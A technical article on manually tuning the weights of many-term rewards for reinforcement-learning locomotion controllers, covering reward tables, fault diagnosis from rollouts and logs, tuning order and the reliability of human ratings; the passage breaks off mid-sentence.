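# Tuning robot reward weights by hand from training rollouts

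## Many-term rewards and the loop of training, watching and adjusting

Many walking robots now run on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves a controller by trial and error to increase a numerical score, the reward. The trials usually take place in a physics simulator, where a fall does no damage, and engineers then transfer the finished controller to the real robot. An engineer writes the reward, usually as a sum of many measured quantities, such as the gap between commanded and actual speed, the torque in the motors and the tilt of the trunk, each multiplied by a number called its weight. Nobody has a formula for the right weights, so engineers find them by training a controller, watching how the simulated robot moves, changing a few of the weights and training again.

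### Policies, rollouts and returns

Engineers call the trained controller a policy. It is a function, in practice a fairly small neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 32 kg. Their network received the direction of gravity, the trunk's height and motion, recent joint angles and velocities, its own previous output and the velocity an operator commanded. It produced a target position for each of the twelve joints, and a simple spring-and-damper rule converted these targets into torques.

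A rollout is one recorded run of a policy. The robot starts in some state, the policy picks an action, the simulator computes the next state, and so on until the robot falls or time runs out. An engineer can look at the result as a video or as columns of logged numbers. Every step t also yields a reward rₜ, and the return of the rollout is the sum

G = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

where the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Its size is easier to grasp as a half-life. Hwangbo and colleagues used γ = 0.9988 for walking, so a reward 577 steps ahead counts half as much as one now, which at their step length means 5.77 seconds. A half-life of about two seconds gave policies that performed almost as well but stood less naturally. They settled the value for each task by looking at how the trained controllers behaved in simulation. Training then searches for the policy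 with the highest return, averaged over many rollouts.

### The reward as a weighted sum

A robot that has to follow a velocity command might seem to need only one reward term, the match between commanded and actual velocity. CS 123's *Lab 5*, an exercise in which Stanford students train a small quadruped named Pupper, puts the question whether that is enough and answers "In practice… NO". A speed command leaves almost everything about the movement open. In a survey of the field, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, describe what a plain reward for forward motion often produces in a standard simulated humanoid: the joints oscillate at high frequency and the figure glides along. Real hardware cannot move like that. So engineers add further terms, usually in the form

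rₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Each reward term rᵢ measures one thing about the step from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ under action aₜ, and wᵢ is its weight. Ha and colleagues describe summing the weighted terms as a common approach, though the terms can also be multiplied. The engineer defines every term and tunes every weight. According to Ha and colleagues, there are no general rules for defining the terms.

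The reward is a weighted sum, so the return is too: G = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, where Gᵢ is the discounted total of term i over the rollout. The weights therefore set how much of one term can be traded for another without changing the return. If velocity tracking has weight 1 and a penalty has weight 0.1, losing one unit of tracking while avoiding ten units of the penalized quantity leaves the return unchanged. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, so only the ratios between weights determine which policy is best. Hwangbo and colleagues used this when they fixed the penalty for a fall at 1 and tuned everything else relative to it.

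*CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for the Lite3, a commercial quadruped, on a sum of fourteen reward terms. The paper doesn't group the terms, but the table sorts them into task terms for doing the job itself, style terms for how the robot does it, and regularization terms that penalize effort or roughness.

| Kind | Reward term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
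| Task | Linear-velocity tracking | exp(−error²/σ), horizontal velocity | 1.0 |
| Task | Yaw-rate tracking | exp(−error²/σ), turning rate | 0.5 |
| Style | Vertical velocity | squared up-and-down speed of the trunk | −2.0 |
| Style | Roll and pitch rate | squared rocking speed of the trunk | −0.05 |
| Style | Base orientation | squared tilt of the trunk | −0.2 |
| Style | Base height | (height − 0.36)² | −1.0 |
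| Style | Foot air time | time in the air minus 0.5, at touchdown | 1.0 |
| Style | Standstill | distance of joints from their default pose | −0.05 |
| Style | Foot slip | speed of feet that touch the ground | −0.05 |
| Style | Collision | number of unwanted contacts | −1.0 |
| Style | Joint position limit | overshoot past the joint limits | −10.0 |
| Regularization | Torque | sum of squared joint torques | −0.00001 |
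| Regularization | Joint acceleration | sum of squared joint accelerations | −0.00000025 |
| Regularization | Action rate | squared change of action between steps | −0.01 |

Both task terms use a very common form, an exponential that equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and falls towards 0 as the error grows. σ sets how fast it falls. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021), whose published code Yang and colleagues built on, sets σ to 0.25. With that value, the exponential is 0.96 at an error of 0.1 m/s, 0.37 at 0.5 m/s and 0.02 at 1 m/s. The foot air time term adds to the reward when a swing lasts longer than half a second and subtracts from it when a swing is shorter, which discourages small, hurried steps.

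People group reward terms in different ways. The penalties on collisions and joint limits protect the machine and could have a class of their own. *Around the World* (2026), which uses a 270-gram quadruped, lists foot air time and trunk orientation with velocity tracking under "Tracking and task", and keeps "Posture and style" for terms with negative weights. *T-GMP* (2026), which uses humanoids, divides its terms into task, regularization, style and footholds. The grouping doesn't affect training, which uses only the total, but it helps a person decide which weight to change. Of the fourteen terms in the table above, two describe the job and twelve are meant to rule out bad ways of doing it.

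The weights range from 0.00000025 to 10, a factor of 40 million, because squared joint accelerations are much larger numbers than squared tilts. The range does not reflect how important each term is.

### Two nested searches

Once the engineer has set the reward weights, an automatic search for a policy begins. The learner, meaning the training algorithm together with its settings and the length of training, starts from a network with random parameters and improves it in rounds. In each round of Rudin and colleagues' set-up, 4,096 simulated robots each take 24 steps under the current policy, which gives 98,304 samples per round and about 147 million over 1,500 rounds. The computer calculates the reward for every step, and the algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. The reward weights stay fixed throughout, and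 training produces one policy.

The second search goes on around the first, and here a person does the work. The engineer looks at the policy, decides what is wrong with it, changes some weights and starts the learner again. CS 123 gives the students this workflow in three steps: update the reward weights, train the policy, then view the policy and review the training curves. Among researchers it also has a less respectful name, "graduate student descent", which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) records in a footnote. The same paper states the problem formally. It credits the idea to the psychologist and computer scientists Singh, Lewis and Barto, who in 2009 separated the reward that a program maximizes from the fitness by which its designer judges the outcome. In simplified notation:

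R* ∈ argmax E[F(A(R))]

R is a candidate reward, A is the learner, A(R) is the policy that A trains with R, and F is the designer's score for that policy. The best reward is the one whose trained policy scores highest on average. The average is necessary because training involves chance, so two runs with identical weights can produce different gaits. When the engineer has already fixed the terms, R is just a list of weights, fourteen in the example above.

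The return cannot serve as F. If an engineer doubles all the weights, the return of an unchanged policy doubles too, although the robot moves exactly as before. Comparing two sets of weights requires a measure that does not depend on either. A task metric, such as velocity error in metres per second, is sometimes enough, but it covers only part of what the designer wants, and a person mostly judges the rest by eye. When Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal, the policy always learned to trot, but often with a dragging leg or with the trunk unreasonably high or low. They tuned the weights until such faults were gone and the policy could be transferred to the physical robot. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, searched for a documented procedure for judging whether one reward is better than another and found none. By their anecdotal account, people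 look at policies trained on the candidate rewards, judge them subjectively, and reflect on how the reward might have caused whatever looks bad.

The formula also shows why this search is slow. F applies only to finished policies, so every evaluation requires a full training run. The result doesn't show which weight to change or by how much. Trying every combination of three values for each of fourteen weights would take about 4.8 million runs, or some 2,200 years at the four hours that Yang and colleagues needed for one run on a laptop. Engineers need far fewer runs because they can often guess from the fault which weight caused it. Hwangbo and colleagues describe two typical faults. The motion looks unnatural when the penalties on joint torque and velocity are low, and the robot stands still when they are high.

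### How common the practice is

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. In a second small survey, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and wrote to authors to ask how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight groups that described their process had set up a linear reward and then changed its weights or terms by hand until the learner produced a policy that satisfied them.

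Booth and colleagues later cite the driving result as covering all the surveyed publications, but eight replies are too few to support that. Neither survey focused on legged-robot researchers, and both rely on researchers' accounts of their own work. Still, the results agree with each other and with the available evidence on legged robots. Ha and colleagues present manual tuning as ordinary practice in the field and call balancing task and regularization terms "a laborious task". A university course teaches the loop as the normal workflow. Knox and colleagues suspect that any reward published without an account of its design involved trial and error.

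### How one turn of the loop came down to minutes

Tuning reward weights by hand is practical only if training is fast. Before 2019, most advanced work on learned walking stayed in simulation, because learning a complex skill on a physical robot typically took weeks or months of running time. Engineers mostly built walking controllers for real robots by hand, which took months for each new manoeuvre. Hwangbo and colleagues showed that policies trained purely in simulation could control ANYmal better than its best hand-built controller. Interconnects' *Pretraining quadrupeds* starts its history of how the method spread with their paper. Training a walking policy on one personal computer took four hours and covered nine days of simulated experience, while a policy for getting up after a fall took eleven hours. Hwangbo and colleagues also noted that all the necessary tuning now happened in simulation,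 and they expected development time to keep shrinking as computers improved.

Training time shrank a great deal within three years. Until then, most set-ups had simulated the robots on a computer's main processor and trained the network on its graphics card, so large amounts of data had to move between the two. Rudin and colleagues moved everything onto a single graphics card and simulated thousands of robots there at once. Training then took under four minutes on flat ground and under twenty on slopes, stairs and obstacles. They list earlier quadruped projects on difficult ground that had needed 12, 82, 88 and 120 hours. The comparison slightly favours the new method, since Rudin and colleagues say they were not after the most robust policy possible. Still, faster training lets an engineer revise a set-up more often in the same time, which they give as a reason for the work. They used the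 speed that way themselves, running many trainings and reducing the set-up to its essential parts.

Humanoids took longer because they have more joints and fall more easily, and because the measures that prepare a policy for the real world (rough ground, random pushes, varied friction and mass) had pushed their training back to many hours. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, cut this to 15 minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card with those measures in place. They write that humanoid rewards have often had twenty terms or more, which makes tuning difficult. As part of their method, they used fewer than ten, adding a term only where training needed it, so that they could try many settings quickly. *STRIDE* (2026) computes the reward for humanoid walking from the robot's inertial sensor alone, aiming to make learning fast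 enough to do on the real robot.

Some set-ups are slower. The quadruped policies of Yang and colleagues took about four hours each to train. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes a humanoid policy that needed 5.5 hours of preliminary training by imitation and then 31.5 hours of reinforcement learning, on the same model of graphics card that Seo and colleagues used. In an eight-hour day, an engineer with one such card could see the results of about thirty changes if each run took fifteen minutes, or of two if each took four hours, but a 37-hour run started in the morning would not finish until the following night.

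By 2026, language models sometimes adjusted the weights instead of people. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an agent built on a language model adjusted a quadruped's reward through more than a dozen waves of experiments. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems in which language models write the whole reward as program code. Most of these rewards are still weighted sums, and after the first round the models mainly tune the coefficients.

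## Reading a rollout: from a faulty gait to a suspect weight

Engineers usually trace a fault in a rollout back to a weight by naming the fault, finding the reward term that should have prevented it, and asking how the policy could still get a high return.

Jahany (2026), in *Training a Custom Quadruped from Scratch in Isaac Lab*, describes a robot with two joints per leg that learned to crawl on its shins "like skis" after fifteen hours of training in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for training robots in simulation. The policy earned full reward for speed. It also earned a healthy reward for gait, because the gait term checked only whether the legs alternated, which they could do on shins as well as on feet. The simulator ended a run when the torso or a thigh touched the ground, but it allowed contact with the lower leg, which was supposed to serve as the foot. To close these two gaps, Jahany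 recommends a target for trunk height and either a penalty for shin contact or an early end to the run. The leg design also contributed to the problem. The leg could not swing sideways and had no ankle, which made standing hard and crawling easy, and no reward could change that.

Jahany's next robot had three joints per leg and at one stage hopped, with all four feet leaving the ground together. The reward already penalized vertical speed, with a weight of −2.0 against 1.0 for following the commanded velocity, but by a rough calculation this penalty was too small to stop the hopping. If a hop keeps the robot in the air for 0.2 seconds, the trunk takes off at about 1 m/s, and its squared vertical speed averages about 0.32 over the flight. The penalty is then 0.64, while good velocity tracking adds up to 1.0, so the two terms can still give a positive total while the robot is airborne. Jahany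 suggests a larger penalty, a height term or a rule that two feet must always touch the ground, but doesn't report trying any of them.

### From the fault to the term

Other practitioners link faults to reward terms in much the same way. The *Parameter Tuning Guide* for Unitree's G1 humanoid gives the purpose of every weight, and Menlo's *Reward Design* does the same for the Asimov humanoid. *Design Notes* covers another two-legged robot. NVIDIA's *Training Tips* collects one team's rules of thumb, and Morgenstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, went through common failures in a webinar for robot builders. In the forum thread *Legged robots stand still despite the rewards*, RainJCloude asked why a Solo12 quadruped would not walk with the reward that worked for ANYmal, and the first person to reply suspected that the penalty for moving was too high.

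| What the video shows | What people usually suspect | Where the link comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Joints tremble | Weak penalties on action rate, joint velocity or joint acceleration | *Parameter Tuning Guide*, NVIDIA |
| Feet drag or slide | Weak or missing terms for foot air time, foot clearance or foot slip | Jahany, *Parameter Tuning Guide* |
| Trunk bobs, or the robot hops | Weak penalty on vertical velocity, no height term | Jahany, *Parameter Tuning Guide* |
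| Trunk leans | Weak orientation penalty | *Parameter Tuning Guide*, Menlo |
| Robot crouches | Weak or missing base-height term | *Parameter Tuning Guide* |
| Shins touch the ground | Contact penalty that leaves out the shins, no height term | Jahany |
| Rapid stutter steps or shuffling | Penalty for falling that outweighs everything else; weak air-time term | Morgenstein, Menlo |
| Robot stamps its feet | Weak penalty on contact force | Menlo |
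| Robot limps | Weak symmetry penalty | *Design Notes* |
| Robot stands still | Penalties on movement too large for the task terms | Reply to RainJCloude |

These links are good first guesses, based mostly on experience and on what each term measures rather than on experiments that changed one weight at a time. Several rows list more than one suspect weight, and the remedies differ. For stutter steps, one person might lower the fall penalty and another might raise the air-time weight.

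The name of a term can mislead too, because what the term measures may depend on a list of body parts and a force threshold that the name doesn't mention. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) defines a typical contact penalty as the number of contacts above a force threshold on "undesired" parts of the body. Parts missing from the list can touch the ground without penalty. In the example code in *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to LeggedGym-Ex, an open framework for legged robots, a foot counts as touching the ground when the vertical force on it exceeds 1. A foot that skims the floor more lightly counts as being in the air, although it looks like dragging in the video. So before changing a weight, it's worth checking whether the term measures the fault.

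### What the log adds to the video

A video usually shows a few robots for a few seconds, while the log averages over thousands of simulated ones. Jahany published part of the log for the robot that had hopped. An episode in this log is one run during training, which ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps (20 seconds).

| Training round | Mean reward | Episode length (steps) | Episodes ending in a fall | Gait term | Velocity term | Velocity error | Action noise |
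|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.37 | 18 | 100% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 42.53 | 251 | 80% | 1.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1,500 | 48.70 | 292 | 73% | 2.39 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.12 |

The gait and velocity columns show part of the return, split by term. Miller (2026), in *The art of robot reinforcement learning*, calls this breakdown "your primary debugging tool", because it reveals a policy that collects, say, an energy bonus while it neglects the task. PyTorch's checklist *Debugging RL* explains that one term may be easier to improve than the rest. In Jahany's log, the gait term ends up three times as large as the velocity term, and Jahany reads its rise as the strongest sign that the robot had discovered coordinated foot timing. But by Jahany's account, the hop seen earlier in the same run also satisfied the gait term, so the term's value alone could not distinguish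 a trot from a hop.

Per-term values can also mislead because LeggedGym-Ex adds up each term over an episode and divides by the maximum episode length, not the actual one. If a robot stays up twice as long, the logged value of every term doubles, even if the robot walks no better.

For a student project on the Unitree Go2 quadruped, NYU Tandon's *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control for Autonomous Systems I* suggests task metrics such as velocity error, trunk tilt, number of foot slips, episode length and estimated energy use. These metrics also need interpretation. In Jahany's log, the velocity error grew tenfold while the robot got better. Jahany explains that a robot that collapses at once never really attempts the commanded speed, so its velocity errors show up only when it can stay on its feet.

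Episode length shows whether the robot survives. Jahany's robot stayed up for an average of 292 steps, or just under six seconds. If episode length drops towards zero during training, NVIDIA concludes that ending the run now yields more reward than continuing and collecting penalties. A user of NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, seems to have had this problem with a home-made quadruped. The mean reward rose from very low to around zero, which looks like learning, but the episodes shrank to almost nothing. The robot appeared, thrashed its legs, touched the ground and started over.

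The last two signals describe the learner more than the robot. The usual training algorithm fits both the policy and a second network, the value function, which predicts the return from the current state. The value loss is the error in that prediction. NVIDIA's team wants it below about 1.0 and scales down all the reward weights together when it stays too high. This keeps the ranking of policies the same but gives the network smaller numbers to predict. The team found that this rescaling can matter more than expected.

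Action noise is the randomness in a policy's actions that makes the robot try different things during training. The network outputs an average action and a standard deviation for each joint, and the program draws the actual action at random from that range. The standard deviation usually starts near 1 and should shrink during training without reaching zero. Morgenstein ranks action noise above rewards and success rates as the number to watch. If it doesn't settle, the policy has not learned what its actions do, and the rollout is little help in judging the weights.

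### When the reward rises and the robot gets no better

NVIDIA's first rule for reading these curves is that if the reward climbs while the task metrics stagnate, "your reward function is wrong". The learner raises the weighted sum in whatever way it can. If the total has gone up but the robot follows its commands no better than before, the gain must have come from other terms, perhaps from smaller penalties or from a style term that the robot can satisfy without walking. The split by term shows which ones. More training under the same weights will mostly produce more of the same behavior.

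The rule has two exceptions. Early in training, a robot often learns to stay upright before it learns to go where it should, so the reward can rise for a while without any progress on the task. Late in training, a flat task metric may be what the engineer wants, so the rule applies when the metric is both flat and poor. Morgenstein keeps training two to five times longer than the reward curve seems to require, because the policy improves on the large task terms first and the small regularization terms smooth the motion only afterwards. During that later phase, velocity error barely changes while the gait improves.

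### When more weight makes the fault worse

The reward term for foot air time shows how a sensible diagnosis can go wrong. In *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, a discussion on Isaac Lab's forum, a user has a small quadruped that walks but hardly lifts its feet. This term is the obvious suspect, but when the user raises its weight from 0.125 to a very large value, the result is "strange behaviors". A second user reports that a Go2 moves with a bouncing gait without the term and never learns to take a step with it.

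In its common form, the term adds this amount each time a foot touches down:

w × (t_air − 0.5)

Here t_air is how long the foot was in the air, in seconds, and w is the weight. A swing of 0.6 seconds adds 0.1w, a swing of 0.2 seconds subtracts 0.3w, and a foot that never leaves the ground adds nothing. A robot with quick, short steps can therefore raise its reward either by taking longer swings or by not stepping at all. Longer swings reduce the penalty gradually and earn a reward only beyond 0.5 seconds, while keeping the feet down removes the penalty immediately. At the start of training, the legs only twitch and swings last a few hundredths of a second, so each touchdown subtracts nearly 0.5w.

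How much this matters depends on w. LeggedGym-Ex multiplies every weight by the length of a control step, typically 0.02 seconds, so a term that applies at every step, such as velocity tracking with weight 1, can add up to 1.0 per second. Suppose each of four feet alternates between 0.2 seconds in the air and 0.2 seconds on the ground. That makes ten touchdowns per second, and each subtracts 0.3 × 0.02 × w, for a total of 0.06w per second. With a weight of 0.125 the loss is 0.0075 per second, too little to influence the gait much. With a weight of 20 it is 1.2, more than perfect velocity tracking can add. An engineer who responds to low feet by raising the weight far enough can therefore make a gait with short steps lose more reward than it gains from tracking.

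This fits both complaints in the forum thread, but it doesn't settle them. The second user had also tried a lower threshold, which should have helped but didn't. Nobody in the thread posted a solution.

The term also measures time rather than height, so a foot can satisfy it by hovering a centimetre above the floor for half a second. If a robot doesn't lift its feet, a foot-clearance term addresses the fault more directly. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) uses one based on the squared difference between a swinging foot's height and a target height, multiplied by the foot's speed.

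If the engineer does want longer steps, they can change more than one part of the formula. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.3 seconds, so a 0.2-second swing is penalized a third as much per unit of weight. The humanoid reward in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) avoids negative values. It adds the air time of the current or previous swing, whichever is shorter, up to 0.75 seconds, so short steps earn little without being penalized. *Affordance-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Pedipulation* (2026) switches the term off when the robot is told to stand, because the term would otherwise reward marching on the spot.

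Formulas copied from publications can also contain errors. The reward table in *Reference Free Platform Adaptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) multiplies (swing time − 0.5) by −3. Used as printed, this term would reward short steps and penalize long ones, the opposite of the intended effect, so the sign is probably a misprint.

In the log, the air-time term rises towards zero both when the robot's steps get longer and when it stops stepping. Plotting the average swing time and the number of touchdowns shows which has happened.

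### Faults that no weight should fix

Some faults that look like a bad reward come from the robot model, the motors or the learner. In *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, Frizza (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube, but the arm trembled and hovered near the cube without lifting it. Frizza first tried to penalize the trembling by applying the joint-velocity penalty to all movement instead of only to speeds above 0.5 radians per second. This helped a little, but the penalty squares the speed, so a tremor of 0.1 radians per second counts as only 0.01.

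The remedy that worked was to lower the motor gains, meaning the stiffness in the spring-and-damper rule that turns target positions into torques. Morgenstein explains why high stiffness causes jitter. If a motor can deliver at most 30 newton-metres and the stiffness is 300 newton-metres per radian, any target 0.1 radians or more away produces full torque. Early in training, when the policy tries random targets, nearly all of them drive the joint at full torque in one direction or the other. Moderate and extreme actions then have almost the same effect, so training may produce a jerky policy. Morgenstein sets the stiffness so that the motor reaches its limit only when the target lies at the opposite end of the joint's range. For a range of 2 radians, this motor would get a stiffness of 15 newton-metres per radian.

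Frizza had spent a lot of time on new reward terms and different weights, but all of these turned out to be "red herrings". The arm learned best with the default reward once the underlying problems were fixed, which included lowering the gains and correcting how the simulated gripper touched the cube. The extra terms were still of some use for diagnosis, because when an arm is rewarded for closing its gripper and still can't hold the cube, the reward is probably not the problem.

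Running the robot without a policy is a simple way to test its model. In *Physics causing jumps on humanoid robot on flat ground*, another NVIDIA forum post, a user tried to train a G1 to balance and saw it slide across the floor. The robot also slid and jumped in an empty scene with no policy, so a reward weight could not have been the cause. Changing the physics solver's settings helped. NVIDIA recommends similar checks before any training: letting the robot settle under gravity, commanding it to stand and seeing whether it creeps, and driving every joint to its limits. *training troubleshooting*, a guide for another G1 project, traces sliding feet to different default joint angles in two simulators and to missing rotor inertia in the motors.

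When simulation and hardware don't match, NVIDIA advises correcting the model rather than trying to "compensate with rewards". Skills that a policy learns under the wrong physics won't carry over to the real robot. Menlo reports that reward changes alone didn't get Asimov walking on hardware. That took better models of the motors and of timing, and sensor inputs closer to the real robot's.

Some faults that appear only on hardware do start in the reward, so the advice has exceptions. *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025) trained a quadruped to run across stepping stones, but the real robot's feet bounced when they landed. The paper traced this to a reward for reaching the final target, which had encouraged the policy to bring the feet down fast. Adding a penalty on the foot's landing speed reduced the bouncing.

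The learner can also be at fault. Miller struggled with a basic task for weeks before running an automatic search over the training algorithm's settings, which turned out to be the problem. Miller had left the search as a last resort because it felt like more effort than tinkering with the reward. When a robot gets stuck standing still, the last row of the fault table, the *Parameter Tuning Guide* advises more random exploration, which means changing a setting of the learner rather than the reward.

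### How far to trust the eye

All of this assumes that a person watching the video can tell a good rollout from a bad one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small test of that assumption. Two raters watched 257 clips of simulated robots and scored each on a five-point scale for completion (whether the robot did the task). For most clips they also scored naturalness (whether the robot did the task the way the rater expected). They did not know which method had produced each clip. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmarks' scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and the benchmark scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

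| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (an arm presses buttons, opens drawers) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (an arm feeds, washes or scratches a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

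The two low correlations have different causes. On Assistax the raters were too generous. They saw the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but from the camera's distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right spot, and they couldn't see how hard it pressed. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the task's standard reward but at one point pushed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms, which a plot of contact force would have shown immediately.

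HumanoidBench's score rewards upright forward motion, and policies that flailed their way forward did well on it. The raters were stricter. Of 73 naturalness ratings for these clips, 70 were the lowest possible, all given with high confidence. The raters were probably right, so the weak correlation between their ratings and the benchmark score is mainly evidence against the benchmark.

People also agreed less on style than on success. The correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, though these figures come from only 24 and 17 clips that both had seen. A colleague might therefore rank the same gaits differently from the person tuning the style terms. Raters' confidence didn't reliably indicate how close their ratings were to the benchmark score. Low-confidence ratings were slightly closer than medium-confidence ones, although the differences were too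 small to be sure of.

Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the study's purpose. Language models, not engineers, had written the rewards behind the clips, and no task involved a quadruped following velocity commands. The correlations may well differ for an engineer who has watched the same robot for months and can check a suspicion against the log.

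## The order in which practitioners set the weights

Engineers seldom tune all the weights at once, because a fault is easier to trace in a reward with three terms than in one with twenty. They first get the robot to do its job at all, then work on how it moves.

The guides all start this way but differ on what comes next. Menlo's *Tutorial 6*, written for the Asimov humanoid, begins with velocity tracking and an upright trunk, then adds foot air time and other stepping terms, and ends with smoothness and safety. In Stanford CS123's *Lab 4*, another exercise with the Pupper quadruped, students add penalties on effort second and everything else third. *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's open-source workflow for training humanoids, includes a few basic penalties from the start to rule out unsafe behavior, then adds style terms and the remaining regularization once the robot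 can do its task. NVIDIA's training tips call for a style term when an ugly motion appears and regularization once the task is learnable, instead of a fixed order. None of these guides reports an experiment comparing different orders.

Engineers set the weights in this order, but a policy does not learn in the same order. When the Stanford students add an effort penalty, they rerun the whole notebook, so the new policy starts from random parameters and its reward contains both velocity and effort from the first step.

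### Getting the robot to do the task

Before any training, Zhao and colleagues test the robot model much as NVIDIA's tips recommend. They also push the simulated robot by hand and display two mirrored copies side by side, which exposes a joint that turns the wrong way. Then they check the reward in a viewer that shows every term's weight and current contribution while the engineer moves the robot or an object. This lets the engineer spot a contact term that never switches on before wasting a training run. The engineer can start training when the model passes these tests and each term reacts correctly. For arms, Elle Miller suggests checking whether the arm can learn to reach towards a point before training it on a harder task such as juggling.

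The Pupper students then give weights to only two terms, linear velocity and turning rate, and set the first to about double the second. The rewards for the Lite3 quadruped and Asimov have the same two-to-one ratio, as does the one in *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains policies for many robot bodies. Projects may simply copy this convention from one another. Training Pupper takes about twenty minutes. Early videos show it moving more or less at random. The reward should climb steadily and then level off. By then the robot responds to commands, but it doesn't match the commanded speed exactly and its gait looks unnatural.

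NVIDIA's advice to give the task the highest weight makes more sense if it refers to how much each term contributes to the total reward, not to the weight itself. Asimov's reward works with a weight of 1.0 on velocity tracking and −5.0 on trunk tilt. An upright robot has almost no tilt to penalize, so tracking can still contribute far more to the total.

The guides tell engineers to move on when the task is "solved" or "learnable", without giving a figure. Some projects automate the decision with a threshold on a task metric. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), which describes a humanoid trained in stages, warns that a threshold chosen by intuition may be higher than any policy can reach, or so low that every policy passes. The paper recommends running a simple reference controller first, setting the threshold no higher than its average score, and logging how often the threshold stops a policy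 from advancing.

### Adding style and regularization

Engineers add a style term when the video shows something they don't want. NVIDIA's examples are keeping the feet parallel and the torso upright, and Menlo adds the air-time term to make the robot lift its feet. After each addition, it makes sense to check the task metric as well as the video, because a term that improves the gait may also slow the robot down.

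Video is less useful for setting the regularization weights. NVIDIA warns that high friction or damping in the simulator can make a policy look smooth while it sends rough commands that real motors will not follow, so the engineer has to look at the commands themselves. NVIDIA considers the penalty on action rate the most important regularization term for moving a policy to hardware, and recommends squaring the change in action between steps. Adding a penalty on action acceleration, which is how much that change itself varies from step to step, smooths the motion further.

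Zhao and colleagues measured joint acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and violations of joint limits, then ran the policy in a second simulator. They found that policies that consistently violated joint limits reliably failed there, so they trained these policies further with the measurements as feedback. In the Stanford lab, the finished Pupper should walk stably at up to 0.75 m/s, and students also check whether it can stand still when the command is zero.

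### Why small penalties need long training

Morgenstein puts the task terms and the penalties into the reward together and lets the size of the weights decide roughly what the policy learns first. The argument depends on the value function, the network that predicts the return. At each step, the learner compares the prediction with what happened:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) is the predicted return from the current state, and δₜ is the prediction error. A positive error makes the action more likely. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the error is too, δₜ = Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ,ₜ, where δᵢ,ₜ is the error in predicting term i. A term with a small weighted value hardly affects δₜ while a large term is still hard to predict.

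With the Lite3 action-rate weight of −0.01, if the action for each of twelve joints changes by 0.3 between steps, the penalty is 0.01 × 12 × 0.3², or about 0.011 per step. Learning to follow the velocity command can add up to 1.0 per step, about ninety times as much as removing this penalty entirely. Once the velocity error has fallen to 0.05 m/s, however, perfect tracking would add only another 0.01 (with σ at 0.25), about as much as smoothing the actions.

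The reward curve looks flat by that stage, so Morgenstein keeps training two to five times longer, typically for 20,000 to 30,000 rounds with about 4,000 simulated robots. Zhao and colleagues also usually train for 20,000 steps, which takes about ten hours for their walking tasks, although the reward often levels off early. The final training in the Stanford lab is supposed to run for at least 300 million simulated steps, and the instructor used a billion for a really good policy. An engineer who stops when the curve flattens may see jitter and raise the action-rate weight, even though longer training with the old weight would have smoothed the motion.

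The formula follows from the definitions, but the advice based on it comes from experience. Morgenstein calls reward tuning "very much an art and not a science" and doesn't measure the prediction error for each term. Zhao and colleagues don't compare their long runs with shorter ones. Difficulty matters as well as weight, since staying upright often comes before following commands. The factor of two to five is best treated as a rule of thumb for the usual algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which discards its data after each round. Seo and colleagues ran humanoid policies on hardware after much shorter training, using algorithms that store and reuse past experience.

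### Penalties from the start or later

Early in training, when a robot earns little reward for tracking, penalties are most likely to teach it to stand still. Many projects avoid this by starting with weak penalties and raising them automatically during training. Examples include *Shape Your Body*, work by Seo and colleagues, and *GeCCo* (2025), which starts its penalties at zero.

Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, measured the effect of waiting. They combined a task reward with a behavior reward for things like smoothness and low effort:

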